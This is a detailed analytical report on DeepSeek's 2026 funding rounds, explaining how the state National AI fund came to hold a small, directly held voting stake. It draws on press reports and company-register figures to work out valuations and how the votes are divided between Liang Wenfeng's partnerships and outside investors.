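# The Chinese state's voting stake in DeepSeek

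## DeepSeek, the national AI fund and the terms needed to follow the deal

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer of large language models, the kind of AI that runs chatbots and writes code. In June 2026 the Hangzhou-based company closed its first round of outside funding, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. Commercial investors had to put their money into a partnership that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, manages, and got no vote in DeepSeek. The exception was a state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the National AI fund), which invested about 1 billion yuan ($150 million) directly in the company and reportedly kept its vote and its freedom to sell. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) attributes these terms to The Information, a US technology news outlet,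 and notes that Reuters could not verify them.

### A research lab on a hedge fund's profits

Liang came to AI from finance, through his hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, and *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) names High-Flyer as its owner. For three years the hedge fund's profits paid for the research. *DeepSeek首次融资落地*, an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, describes a policy of "zero financing" in that period and a reputation for putting research first. Liang controlled nearly the whole company and repeatedly turned down outside money, according to Fortune (2026).

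DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 for two of its models, V3 and R1. They drew praise in Silicon Valley and upset American assumptions about Chinese AI, especially because DeepSeek had built them with less computing power and under US export restrictions on advanced chips. Staying at that level was expensive. 机器之心 attributes the change of policy to the rising costs of computing and of competing for top researchers, which High-Flyer's profits could no longer comfortably cover.

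DeepSeek began fundraising in April 2026 and attracted many investors. According to Fortune, its reported valuation rose from $10 billion in mid-April to $20 billion within three weeks, and to between $45 billion and $50 billion by 6 May. Liang himself invested 20 billion yuan, twenty times as much as the National AI fund. DeepSeek did not need the fund's 1 billion yuan to fill the round, so the size of that investment can hardly explain the fund's better terms.

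Shareholders with enough votes could press DeepSeek to depart from Liang's plans. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Fan and Li also report a pledge to keep developing open-source models and a warning from management that research would come before quick revenue.

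A second round followed within months. DeepSeek suspended it in July, partly because Liang was annoyed by online reports of remarks made to investors, and then raised 105.5 billion yuan by the end of October. The national AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which again relays The Information.

### How the parts of the deal work

Suppose a founder owns all of Lantern, an invented software firm. The public register lists Lantern's registered capital, the sum its owners have subscribed, as 9 million yuan. This figure is used to divide up ownership and doesn't indicate what the business is worth.

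Investors now agree to pay 100 million yuan for a tenth of Lantern. That values the whole company at 1 billion yuan, which is the post-money valuation because it includes the new cash. To give the investors their tenth, Lantern raises its registered capital to 10 million yuan and records 1 million of it in their name. It also keeps the other 99 million they paid, but as a premium, which doesn't add to anyone's recorded stake.

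Ten investors each put 10 million yuan into Lantern. Nine of them invest through a limited partnership. This has a general partner, who makes the decisions and is liable for the debts, and limited partners, who supply money, can lose only what they put in and take no part in management. Lantern's founder is the general partner. The partnership is a holding platform, meaning that it does nothing except hold a stake in Lantern. The tenth investor, a state fund, buys its stake directly.

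| Owner on the register | Pays in this round | Registered capital | Stake | Who casts the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | nothing | 9.0 million yuan | 90% | Founder |
| Holding platform (nine investors) | 90 million yuan | 0.9 million yuan | 9% | Founder, as general partner |
| State fund | 10 million yuan | 0.1 million yuan | 1% | State fund |

Each of the nine has a 1% economic interest in Lantern, the same as the state fund. But the partnership is the shareholder in their place, and the founder votes on its behalf. If votes follow recorded stakes, as they usually do, the founder still casts 99% of the votes after selling a tenth of the company.

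A five-year lock-up would also bar the nine from selling during that period. If the founder then took Lantern in a direction they disliked, they could neither vote against it nor leave. The state fund could do both, but it would lose the vote 99 to 1 and would still have to find a buyer. An ordinary vote attached to a small stake therefore gives very little influence by itself, and any more has to come from an additional right or from who the shareholder is.

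DeepSeek's registered capital is likewise far smaller than its valuation. After the first round, it was 16.4475 million yuan, of which the National AI fund held about 0.28%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, disclosed in July that a fund it had backed paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, as AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reported. That price implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan, some twenty thousand times the registered capital.

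DeepSeek has two holding platforms, Hangzhou Chengli for the first round and Hangzhou Chengyan for the second. The partner in charge of a platform can be a company. Chengyan's is a consulting company that is 99% owned by Liang, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, a report for the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily. According to the same report, one state-owned investor stayed out of the second round because its own rules did not let it enter such a structure. This suggests that a state fund may buy directly to comply with its rules rather than to gain influence. Not all state investors have such a rule, since the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom both invested through Chengyan.

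### The National AI fund and its owners

The National AI fund is a limited partnership. It dates from 17 January 2025 and has 60.06 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) of capital, Qi reported, citing the company-data service Qichacha. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports days before, and DeepSeek released R1 days afterwards, so DeepSeek's sudden fame did not influence the fund's design.

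The national AI fund has two partners. The sole limited partner is the third phase of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state chip fund that the press calls the Big Fund. It supplied 60 billion yuan, according to Zhang (2025) in *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support*. The manager, Guozhitou (Shanghai) Private Equity Fund Management, supplied the remaining 60 million yuan, a tenth of one percent. 田 (2025) gives the manager's full Chinese name in *国家人工智能产业投资基金成立,拓展新产业空间*. In English, it is also called Shanghai Guozhitou Equity Investment Management in Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) and Guozhi Investment elsewhere. Some Chinese writers use "Guozhitou" as a short name for the AI fund itself.

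According to Qi, the fund's manager, Guozhitou, is under a Shanghai state-asset manager. The Big Fund is the only limited partner, so Guozhitou must be the general partner. On paper, Guozhitou therefore decides how to vote the DeepSeek stake, although almost none of the money is its own. Liang also uses a limited partnership to keep commercial investors out of DeepSeek's decisions.

The ministries' role is less clear. In April 2025, an official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said the fund had started under the guidance of that ministry and the Ministry of Finance (The Star, 2025). 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a Chinese survey of three state funds, lists the two ministries as the fund's initiators. Neither description establishes whether a ministry can tell the fund's manager how to vote.

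The fund may invest only in AI, but anywhere along the supply chain, from computing power and algorithms to data and applications. It has a particular interest in embodied AI, which mostly means robots. Officials want it to "invest early, invest small" and to act as patient capital over its 13-year life. DeepSeek is an AI company and suits a long-term investor, but at a valuation of more than $50 billion it is hardly a small or early investment. A five-year ban on selling from 2026 would have ended in 2031, well before the fund's term ends in 2038, so the fund did not need its exemption from the lock-up to repay its partners on time. The fund has also been slow to spend. By October 2026, 战投观察 could trace only about 5.4 billion yuan of investments, in DeepSeek and other AI firms, less than a tenth of its capital.

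The state set up the Big Fund in 2014 to build a domestic chip industry and reduce reliance on foreign technology. Its first phase had about 130 billion yuan, two-thirds of which went into chip manufacturing, and its second, in 2019, had about 200 billion. The third phase followed in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, and it passed 60 billion of that, about 17%, to the National AI fund. TrendForce, a market research firm, counts 19 shareholders in the third phase. They include the Ministry of Finance, the investment arm of China Development Bank, the Shanghai Guosheng Group and four of the largest state banks, among them Bank of China and China Construction Bank. Zhang puts the number of large state banks at six. DeepSeek's billion yuan thus came from the finance ministry and the state banks through two funds, and every body in the chain belongs to the state.

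That chain explains why the Big Fund and the National AI fund are often confused. In May 2026 Fortune named the Big Fund as the lead investor in DeepSeek's coming round. A month later Particle.news' *DeepSeek Raises More Than ¥50 Billion in Round That Preserves Founder Control*, a news aggregator's summary, called the National AI fund itself the "Big Fund". The Big Fund did supply 99.9% of the National AI fund's money, but the shareholder on DeepSeek's register is the National AI fund, which has its own manager and mandate. A reader who mistakes the shareholder for a chip fund will look for a motive in chip policy, but the National AI fund's mandate is broader and does not require one. "Lead investor" does not describe the outcome either, since the National AI fund supplied about 2% of the first round. Fortune was writing before the deal closed, and the plan may have changed.

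### The evidence, and two missing documents

Public information about the fund's rights comes from press reports based on anonymous sources. The Information had the fullest account. SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek reportedly raises $7.4B in funding at $50B+ valuation* (2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal also had sources for the valuation. A headline in Techmeme's *Sources* credits Bloomberg with a report, also from unnamed sources, that the fund gained voting rights.

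The company register is more reliable but covers much less. Anyone can look up who owns DeepSeek and how much capital each owner has subscribed, but the entry doesn't record vetoes or resale terms. DeepSeek itself has disclosed little. In late November it had still not revealed details of the second round, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) took the investors' names from registration records. Stock-exchange filings such as Korrun's provide some information on prices.

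Wei Wei, who heads the industry ministry's science and technology department, told a press conference on 19 October 2026 that the National AI fund had backed a batch of projects, as 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) reported. Wei did not name the projects. According to 战投观察, the fund has never published a list of its holdings.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Chinese company law sets out what a shareholder of this size can do by default. The state has taken small stakes in other Chinese technology firms, and some of those stakes came with powers out of proportion to their size. Economists have studied how firms change once the state invests. Governments in China and abroad have also taken documented actions towards DeepSeek.

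DeepSeek's articles of association and its shareholder agreement would settle most of what is in doubt, but neither is public. The articles are the company's constitution and can change how owners vote and who appoints directors. The shareholder agreement is a private contract among the owners that usually contains any vetoes, information rights and exit terms. Without these documents, outsiders cannot tell whether the fund's "voting rights" amount to 0.28% of the votes or to a say over particular decisions. Even investors may not know. 杨 reports that participants in the second round received little material about DeepSeek, and that those who asked for better conditions were mostly told there was no room to negotiate. A stock-market listing could reveal the terms, because a prospectus normally describes the rights of existing shareholders. Fan and Li reported in July that DeepSeek had begun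 preparing for a listing and might file before the end of 2026.

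## What press reports say about the terms

### The negotiation, April to June 2026

Liang at first wanted only a token investment. AI researchers usually receive most of their pay in stock options, and competitors were offering DeepSeek's staff huge pay packages to leave. Selling a few shares would set a value for the company, and therefore for the options, as the Financial Times' *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China’s ‘Big Fund’ leads investment talks* explained.

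On 17 April 2026, The Information reported DeepSeek's fundraising at a valuation of more than $10 billion, citing five people. By 22 April, it was reporting talks with Tencent and Alibaba at a valuation of more than $20 billion, citing four people.

Press reports first mentioned a state investor on 6 May, when the Financial Times cited four people as saying that the Big Fund was seeking to lead the round at a valuation of about $45 billion. The same day, Reuters' *DeepSeek Targets $50 Billion Valuation in First Funding Round* (2026) named a different state investor, the National AI fund, which one source said was in talks to be "a lead investor". Three sources put the valuation at up to $50 billion. The two reports may well describe one offer, since nearly all of the National AI fund's money comes from the Big Fund. The Financial Times noted that the Big Fund's third phase had a mandate for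 chip equipment and materials, and that the fund had not publicly backed any other developer of large language models. In mid-June, NextFin News' *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) still called the state's route into the deal "murky".

Neither report gave the amount the state fund planned to invest, so how far it later pulled back is unknown. The first public sign that it was pulling back came quickly. On 8 May The Information reported, citing two people, that Liang planned to invest the most money himself and that the round might reach 50 billion yuan.

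By 3 June, Reuters' *DeepSeek Slated to Raise $7 Billion in Maiden Funding Round* (2026) had reported that Liang was committing 20 billion yuan, Tencent was considering 10 billion and the battery maker CATL was looking at 5 billion. The National AI fund was still in final talks. When the round closed in mid-June, the fund's share was about 1 billion yuan, or 2%.

Neither DeepSeek nor the fund has explained the change. *DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu, 2026), an account of the deal for the Chinese outlet "elsewhere", comes closest to an explanation. Liu heard that the quota of "Guozhi Investment", the National AI fund's manager, had changed and that this freed shares for others. Monolith, a venture capital firm, was then able to raise its investment from 1.5 billion to 3 billion yuan. Liu puts the fund's final sum at 980 million yuan and suspects that the aim was to stay below 1 billion. An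 internal approval limit would explain that figure, but Liu doesn't mention one or say which side asked for the change.

Even if Liu is right, that account may cover only the last part of what happened. If all of Monolith's extra 1.5 billion yuan came out of the fund's quota, that quota would previously have been about 2.5 billion, half of CATL's investment and a quarter of Tencent's. That is also too small for a lead investor, so either the fund released much more than Monolith took up or it had already given up the lead by then.

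Liang's own money accounts for only part of the change. In early May Reuters expected a round of $3 billion to $4 billion, or roughly 20 to 27 billion yuan. The final round raised about 30 billion yuan from other investors, so Liang's 20 billion did not replace outside money. His investment explains why he came first, but not why the fund came so far behind Tencent.

### The reported terms

The terms became public on 16 June, Chinese time, when The Information described them, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal. *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) retold that report in detail for Chinese readers. Liang paid 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and CATL 5 billion. The e-commerce company JD.com, the games company NetEase and the venture capital firm IDG Capital paid 3 billion each, and the National AI fund paid 1 billion. With the 3 billion that Liu gives for Monolith,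 these payments account for 48 billion of the round's roughly 50 billion yuan.

People close to Liang told The Information that the five-year lock-up on commercial investors was meant to keep out anyone hoping to sell quickly. Start-ups rarely impose such lock-ups, and investors trade shares in private companies such as ByteDance and OpenAI.

In return for giving up the vote, the commercial investors get priority access to financial information and a preferential right to invest in later rounds. 陈 describes both as normal in venture deals. The second right has some independent support. Someone close to the October round told 杨 that institutions from the first round had been able to claim their allocations before others.

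Liang's team also insisted on verifying the identity of the limited partners in every participating fund, so that shares would not end up with unknown owners. Liu adds that DeepSeek accepted only yuan funds, and that one prominent investor reportedly lost its place because it had sold part of its allocation to backers in the Middle East. According to 杨, the vetting continued in the second round, when DeepSeek turned down a backer that several fund managers had hoped to bring in. Liu reports that Liang's most important condition was that investors not poach DeepSeek's staff or encourage them to start their own companies.

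| Term | Commercial investors | National AI fund |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Through Liang's partnership | Directly into DeepSeek |
| Vote in DeepSeek | No | Yes |
| Five-year lock-up | Yes | No |
| Board seat | Not expected | Not reported |
| Priority financial information | Yes | Not reported |
| Preferential right to join later rounds | Yes | Not reported |

The blanks in the last column matter because early access to the accounts may be worth as much as a vote, and it is unclear from the reports whether the fund has both. As a direct shareholder, the fund probably has some access to information under company law, but no known term of the deal grants it.

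The fund may have received one more concession, which the reports on the terms don't mention. According to Liu, DeepSeek first asked for at least 5 billion yuan from each investor, then lowered the minimum to 1.5 billion because few Chinese funds could invest that much. The Low Down's *How DeepSeek raised its 50 billion yuan round*, an English digest of the same account, repeats both figures. The National AI fund invested less than the lower minimum, so either the minimum never applied to state funds or DeepSeek waived it.

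### Who confirmed what

Reuters could not verify The Information's report on the day it was published, and could not reach DeepSeek. NextFin News noted that the investors had not confirmed the report. But several other outlets had their own sources, which support some parts of the report better than others.

The sums are the best-supported terms. Reuters had published the figures for Liang, Tencent and CATL almost two weeks earlier, and Jiang had a source for a round of about 50 billion yuan. The partnership route is also supported by a Wall Street Journal report, which Chowdhry's *DeepSeek Reportedly Raises $7.4 Billion At More Than $50 Billion Valuation* summarizes as saying that most external investors went through a partnership managed by Liang. Because the summary says "most" and not "all", it is consistent with DeepSeek's register entry, which shows the National AI fund as a direct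 shareholder.

The Information and Bloomberg both report that the fund got a vote, and Bloomberg's headline, as carried by Techmeme, adds that Tencent and JD.com got none. The two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation. The reported exemption from the lock-up has the least support. It appears to rest only on The Information's two sources, and the many English and Chinese articles that repeat it trace back to them.

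### Where the accounts conflict

Chowdhry's summary mentions a five-year holding requirement for investors without mentioning any exception, which could mean that the requirement also covers the National AI fund. But this omission is weak evidence against a report that addresses the point directly, because the summary is very short and mentions none of the fund's special terms.

No outlet has reported that the National AI fund has a board seat. *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (IT之家, 2026), another Chinese retelling of The Information's report, states that the investors were not expected to get board seats. It lists direct entry, no lock-up and a vote as the terms that set the fund apart, and does not mention a seat. *DeepSeek的悖论* (舒书, 2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu, compresses this into one sentence, saying that apart from the National AI fund, outside investors get neither votes nor board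 seats. A reader could easily conclude from this loose wording that the fund has a seat.

A summary printed above the same commentary states that DeepSeek opened voting to the state only on matters related to computing power. That would be a special right limited to one subject, unlike an ordinary shareholder's vote. The article itself doesn't support this claim. 舒书 reports only that the fund keeps its voting rights, then suggests that DeepSeek refused control to every institution but left the state a door where computing was concerned. The summary seems to present this interpretation as a term of the contract. The article is also inconsistent about the votes, since it gives Liang 100% of them but gives the fund some too. 舒书 does warn readers that nobody had officially confirmed the terms.

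Reports differ slightly on how much the fund paid. Liu reports 980 million yuan, while The Information and a Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026) report 1 billion, which is probably 980 million rounded up. At the price that Korrun's fund paid, either sum would buy about 0.28% of DeepSeek.

### Why the National AI fund got different terms

The fund's vote and its freedom to sell may both result from its investing directly rather than through the partnership. The lock-up is probably a clause of the partnership agreement, though this is not established, and an investor outside the partnership would not sign that agreement. If so, DeepSeek made one exception for the fund rather than three, by letting it buy directly. Nobody involved in the deal has publicly explained why DeepSeek allowed this.

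The state may have demanded the vote. Beijing had ways to apply pressure. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that in late April China's top economic planning body told ByteDance and two other AI developers, Moonshot AI and StepFun, not to accept American money without the government's clearance. An AI company that depends on official tolerance to raise money has good reason to agree when a state fund asks for a vote. However, DeepSeek is not among the companies Lazarus names, and no outlet has reported such a demand.

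The course of the negotiation doesn't show whether the government could dictate terms. The state fund started as a prospective lead investor and in the end invested a tenth as much as Tencent, but a state that wanted a legal foothold in DeepSeek would not need to spend much on it. The modest terms reported are a stronger reason for doubt. Officials who were imposing conditions could have asked for a board seat or a veto, and there is no report that the fund got either. But the two sources may not have seen the shareholder agreement, or may not have thought to mention a veto in it.

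Liang may instead have offered the direct stake to gain goodwill or better access to computing power, both of which DeepSeek had reason to want. The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (2026) reports, citing three people familiar with Liang's thinking, that he turned to outside investors after the American developer Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. DeepSeek needs chips to catch up, but US rules keep the best American ones out of China. The Financial Times reported that China produces only a fraction as many AI chips as the United States and is at least two generations behind. DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips, and the Big Fund has financed SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker. A purported transcript of Liang's meeting with investors, excerpted in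 The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, covers Huawei's chips and the gap in computing power with the United States.

This gives Liang a motive, but there is no evidence of a bargain. No report mentions a promise of chips or data center capacity in exchange for the stake, and the National AI fund produces neither. Other investors could also offer practical help. CATL sells power equipment and energy storage to data centers and invested five times as much as the fund, but it still had to go through the partnership. So being useful to DeepSeek's computing plans was not enough to get a vote. Political goodwill is a better explanation, since only a state investor could supply it, though Liang could also have sought it by letting the fund in on the same terms as everyone else.

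The most ordinary explanation is that the fund's own rules left it no choice, as reportedly happened to the state-owned investor that stayed out of the second round. Citing an unnamed person at an investment platform, 杨 writes that this investor was required not to "enter structures" (不进架构), but doesn't identify it or give the rule's full text. There is no report that the National AI fund has a similar rule. Such a rule would still make sense for a public fund, because officials who answer for public money might find it hard to defend leaving their vote to the founder of a company they are funding.

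Other state investors, including China Mobile and China Telecom, did put money in through partnerships. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* (2026) reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions invested in the second round. Liu traced the money behind the first round's funds and found state capital from Xiamen and Ordos behind a fund linked to CATL, and from Zhejiang and Shanghai behind Monolith. These local governments were two steps removed from DeepSeek, as backers of funds that were partners without votes. So there can be no general ban on state money entering such partnerships, though there may be a narrower rule that binds certain government funds but not state-owned companies or local investors.

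The National AI fund's later behavior fits such a rule. The 31 investors that 杨 lists account for all the capital in the second-round platform, and the fund is not one of them. If the fund did invest its reported second billion, it again did so outside the platform. It has also bought direct stakes in other Chinese AI developers. The pattern is only suggestive, because it would look the same if the fund had won a privilege in June and simply kept it.

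Even a firm rule would explain only why the fund could not accept the partnership, not why DeepSeek made an exception for it. When the unnamed state investor could not enter the structure in the second round, it went without a stake. DeepSeek did not need the National AI fund's billion yuan and could have given it the same answer in June. The most likely explanation is that the fund's rules or habits set the form of the investment and its political standing made DeepSeek willing to accept it. We can't tell from the press reports whether anyone had to ask Liang or whether he saw the advantage for himself.

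## What the company register shows

Press reports describe the National AI fund as the only outside investor with a vote in DeepSeek. The fund's share of the vote can be worked out from the company register's entry for Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research, the operating company in which it holds its stake.

### Three capital increases in 2026

At the start of 2025 DeepSeek had 10 million yuan of registered capital and two shareholders, according to Exovera's profile of the company (2025). Liang owned 1% in his own name. The other 99% belonged to Ningbo Cheng'en, a limited partnership in which Liang and several High-Flyer colleagues hold their shares.

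In April 2026 DeepSeek's registered capital rose to 15 million yuan. Liang subscribed the whole increase, according to Liu Xiaojie's Yicai article *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*. This raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%, just over the one-third needed to block major resolutions under Chinese company law.

The National AI fund and Hangzhou Chengli, the holding platform for the first round, became shareholders on 14 July, as 证券时报 reported in *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). The capital rose again on 17 November. Hangzhou Chengyan, the platform for the second round, subscribed 3,438,974 yuan of the increase and the fund subscribed the remaining 32,237 yuan, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地* (2026).

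| | January 2025 | April 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered capital (million yuan) | 10.000 | 15.000 | 16.447 | 19.919 |
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 99% | 66% | 60.19% | 49.70% |
| Liang, directly | 1% | 34% | 31.01% | 25.60% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan | – | – | – | 17.27% |
| Hangzhou Chengli | – | – | 8.52% | 7.04% |
| National AI fund | – | – | 0.28% | 0.39% |

These figures are consistent with nobody having sold shares. Ningbo Cheng'en had 9.9 million yuan of capital throughout, and its percentage fell only because the total grew.

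DeepSeek filed a further change of investors on 24 November, along with its articles of association, but IT之家 gave no details of either. The registered capital was still 19.9187 million yuan in early December, according to DoNews' *梁文锋任职16家企业* (2026), so DeepSeek had not issued more shares. Existing owners may have transferred shares, which would have changed the stakes since 17 November.

### What the fund paid

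The fund's July stake is rounded to 0.28%, but it can be calculated more exactly from the November entry. After its second purchase, the fund held 0.3925% of 19,918,707 yuan, or about 78,180 yuan of capital. Subtracting the 32,237 yuan it had just subscribed leaves about 45,940 yuan from July, which was 0.2793% of the total at that time. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) gives the fund's first payment as about 980 million yuan, the same sum that Liu reported for "elsewhere" in the account of the first round.

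980 million yuan ÷ 0.2793% ≈ 351 billion yuan

This is the post-money valuation of the first round, and it matches the price in Korrun's filing. At that price, a full 1 billion yuan would have bought 0.285%, so 980 million is the better figure. 证券时报 estimated a wider range of 320 to 350 billion yuan from disclosures by Korrun and the supplement maker By-Health. By-Health gave its indirect stake as 0.04%, which is too rounded for a precise estimate.

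The match with Korrun also means that the fund paid the same price as an investor without a vote. Voting shares that the owner may sell are normally worth more than non-voting shares that the owner must keep for five years. If the reported terms are right, DeepSeek gave the fund these advantages at no extra charge, which fits a political or regulatory reason better than a financial one.

The November entry confirms that the fund invested again, buying a further 0.16% of DeepSeek. Without this purchase, the second round would have diluted the fund's stake to 0.23%.

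The reported figures for the second round are slightly inconsistent. Press reports put its size at 105.5 billion yuan and the post-money valuation at 615.5 billion. But the new shares made up 17.43% of the enlarged company, and raising 105.5 billion yuan for that stake implies a valuation of about 605 billion.

Tencent's investment helps to locate the error. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan and owns 9.5653% of Hangzhou Chengyan, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. Tencent therefore got 1.651% of DeepSeek in this round, which again implies a valuation of about 605.5 billion yuan. In October, *梁文锋带飞同学* (冯, 2026) had reported that DeepSeek was raising money at a valuation of 500 billion yuan, and adding the 105.5 billion of new money gives the same result. So the reported valuation is probably about 10 billion yuan too high. The register alone can't settle this because the filing does not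 disclose how much DeepSeek raised, as Yicai Global notes. The 3.44 billion yuan of capital recorded for Hangzhou Chengyan is a thousand yuan for every yuan of DeepSeek capital that the platform holds, plus a few thousand yuan from its general partner, so it doesn't show the sum raised either.

The fund made its second purchase at a company valuation of 605.5 billion yuan and, as in the first round, spent about 980 million yuan. At that valuation, its whole stake was worth about 2.4 billion yuan ($350 million), and it had paid just under 2 billion. The shares from the first round had gained more than 40% in a few months, which is enough to explain the decision to buy more without a political motive.

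### Liang's 20 billion yuan

The shares that DeepSeek issued in July made up 8.8% of the company. At a valuation of 351 billion yuan, they cost about 31 billion. The first round reportedly raised about 51 billion, and the difference is the 20 billion that Liang is said to have invested.

Liang's money doesn't appear in July's new capital. His own subscription stayed at 5.1 million yuan, and he is not among the investors that 东方财富网 lists for Hangzhou Chengli, who together hold almost 100% of it. So the register supports the reported 31 billion from outsiders, but not the 20 billion reported from Liang.

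Liang may have paid for the shares he took in April. If so, he paid 4,000 yuan for each yuan of registered capital, while the outsiders paid about 21,300 in July. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders in April to object to the lower price. Liang may instead have lent DeepSeek the money, contributed it without taking new shares, or promised to pay later. The difference is slight for the National AI fund, which would have ended up with 0.26% instead of 0.28% if Liang had bought new shares in July at the outsiders' price.

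### Who casts the votes

If votes follow registered capital, the fund has 0.39% of them. The other 99.61% belong to Liang and three partnerships, so the next step is to find out who controls the partnerships.

Hangzhou Chengce, a consulting company 99% owned by Liang, manages both holding platforms, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). Its share of one of them, Hangzhou Chengyan, fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the investors joined. Chengce still runs that platform, although it has only about 5,000 yuan of recorded capital there, compared with the investors' 3.44 billion. Liang left the list of partners on the same day, 17 November, as 中新经纬 reported in *超30家公司入股梁文锋旗下企业，中信证券、兆易创新在列，小红书、Vivo等间接入股* (2026), so he now has control only through Chengce.

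The platforms have 24.30% of DeepSeek between them, which together with his direct stake gives Liang 49.91% of the votes. Ningbo Cheng'en has 49.70%. If Cheng'en were independent of Liang, neither would have a majority, and the fund's 0.39% would decide every ordinary vote on which they disagreed. Whether the state's vote is negligible or decisive therefore depends on who controls Cheng'en.

Exovera lists three partners in Cheng'en as of January 2025: Liang with 50.1%, a partnership called Ningbo Chengxin Rouzhao with 49.8%, and a company called Ningbo Chengpu with 0.1%. Chengxin Rouzhao holds shares for senior people at High-Flyer and DeepSeek. According to 冯, three of them, Li Huan, Zheng Dawei and Chen Zhe, own about 9.5% of DeepSeek through it. In October 2026, 冯 still gave Chengxin Rouzhao's share of Cheng'en as 49.80%, so the arrangement seems not to have changed.

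A partnership's general partner has to be one of its partners, and in this case all three lead back to Liang. The first is Liang himself. Chengpu manages Chengxin Rouzhao, and Liang appears to own 68.21% of each. Exovera's table presents that percentage as a holding of the High-Flyer group, but it works as Liang's own share, because it reproduces the figure that Chinese media publish for his total economic interest in DeepSeek:

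Liang's share of Cheng'en: 50.1% + (49.9% × 68.21%) = 84.14%

Liang's share of DeepSeek: 25.60% + (49.70% × 84.14%) = 67.42%

In November, IT之家 put Liang's share at 67.42% and concluded that he had kept absolute control. The same method gives about 81.6% for the summer, the figure in WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of who owns China's leading AI companies. The 84.3% in Liu Xiaojie's April article was out of date, because the April increase had raised Liang's share from that figure to about 89.5%.

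Liang very probably controls all four of the other shareholders. If so, he has about 99.6% of the votes and about 67% of the economic interest. The claim in 舒书's commentary that he has 100% of the votes is wrong only by the fund's 0.39%. The fund's votes could decide an outcome only if his High-Flyer colleagues got Cheng'en to vote against him, even though he owns 84% of it. The partnership agreement might give them a say over some decisions, but there is no sign of a dispute in the public record.

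### State-owned investors in the second round

The state supplied much more money in October than in June. State-owned investors provided 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first, according to figures from The Information relayed by 智东西. Readers can check this against the partner list that 杨 published for Hangzhou Chengyan. If Tencent's 10 billion yuan bought 9.5653% of the platform, the partners paid about 104.5 billion yuan in total, and each partner's payment can be calculated from its share.

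| State-owned investor | Share of Hangzhou Chengyan | Estimated payment (yuan) | Indirect stake in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 billion | 1.32% |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 billion | 1.32% |
| China Life, through a linked fund | 4.78% | 5.0 billion | 0.83% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 billion | 0.50% |
| CICC, an investment bank, through two vehicles | 1.91% | 2.0 billion | 0.33% |
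| SMIC, the chipmaker, through a linked fund | 1.60% | 1.7 billion | 0.28% |
| Total | 26.5% | 27.7 billion | 4.6% |

Adding the National AI fund's 980 million yuan gives about 28.7 billion, or 27% of the round, so the reported share is credible. Comparing it with 2% slightly exaggerates the increase, because the first-round total includes Liang's own 20 billion. The state supplied about 3% of the outside money in that round.

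None of the new state-owned investors got a vote. 郑 reports that the second round again separated economic stakes from votes, and all six invested through Liang's platform. China Mobile's economic stake is more than three times the size of the National AI fund's, but Chengce decides how to vote it. State-owned investors now have about 5% of DeepSeek's economic value and 0.39% of its votes. Between the two rounds, their total investment grew from about 1 billion yuan to about 30 billion, while their share of the votes rose by about a tenth of a percentage point. If the state had wanted formal control, the second round would have been the obvious time to ask for it.

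It is also unclear whether DeepSeek needed the state's money. 智东西, again citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target during the round. Over four months, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, and DeepSeek also wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst. Few investors can pay 8 billion yuan at once, which favors large state-owned companies. But 杨 found that investors wanted more shares than DeepSeek offered, so DeepSeek could probably have chosen other investors. Many participants said they invested partly to support Chinese AI models.

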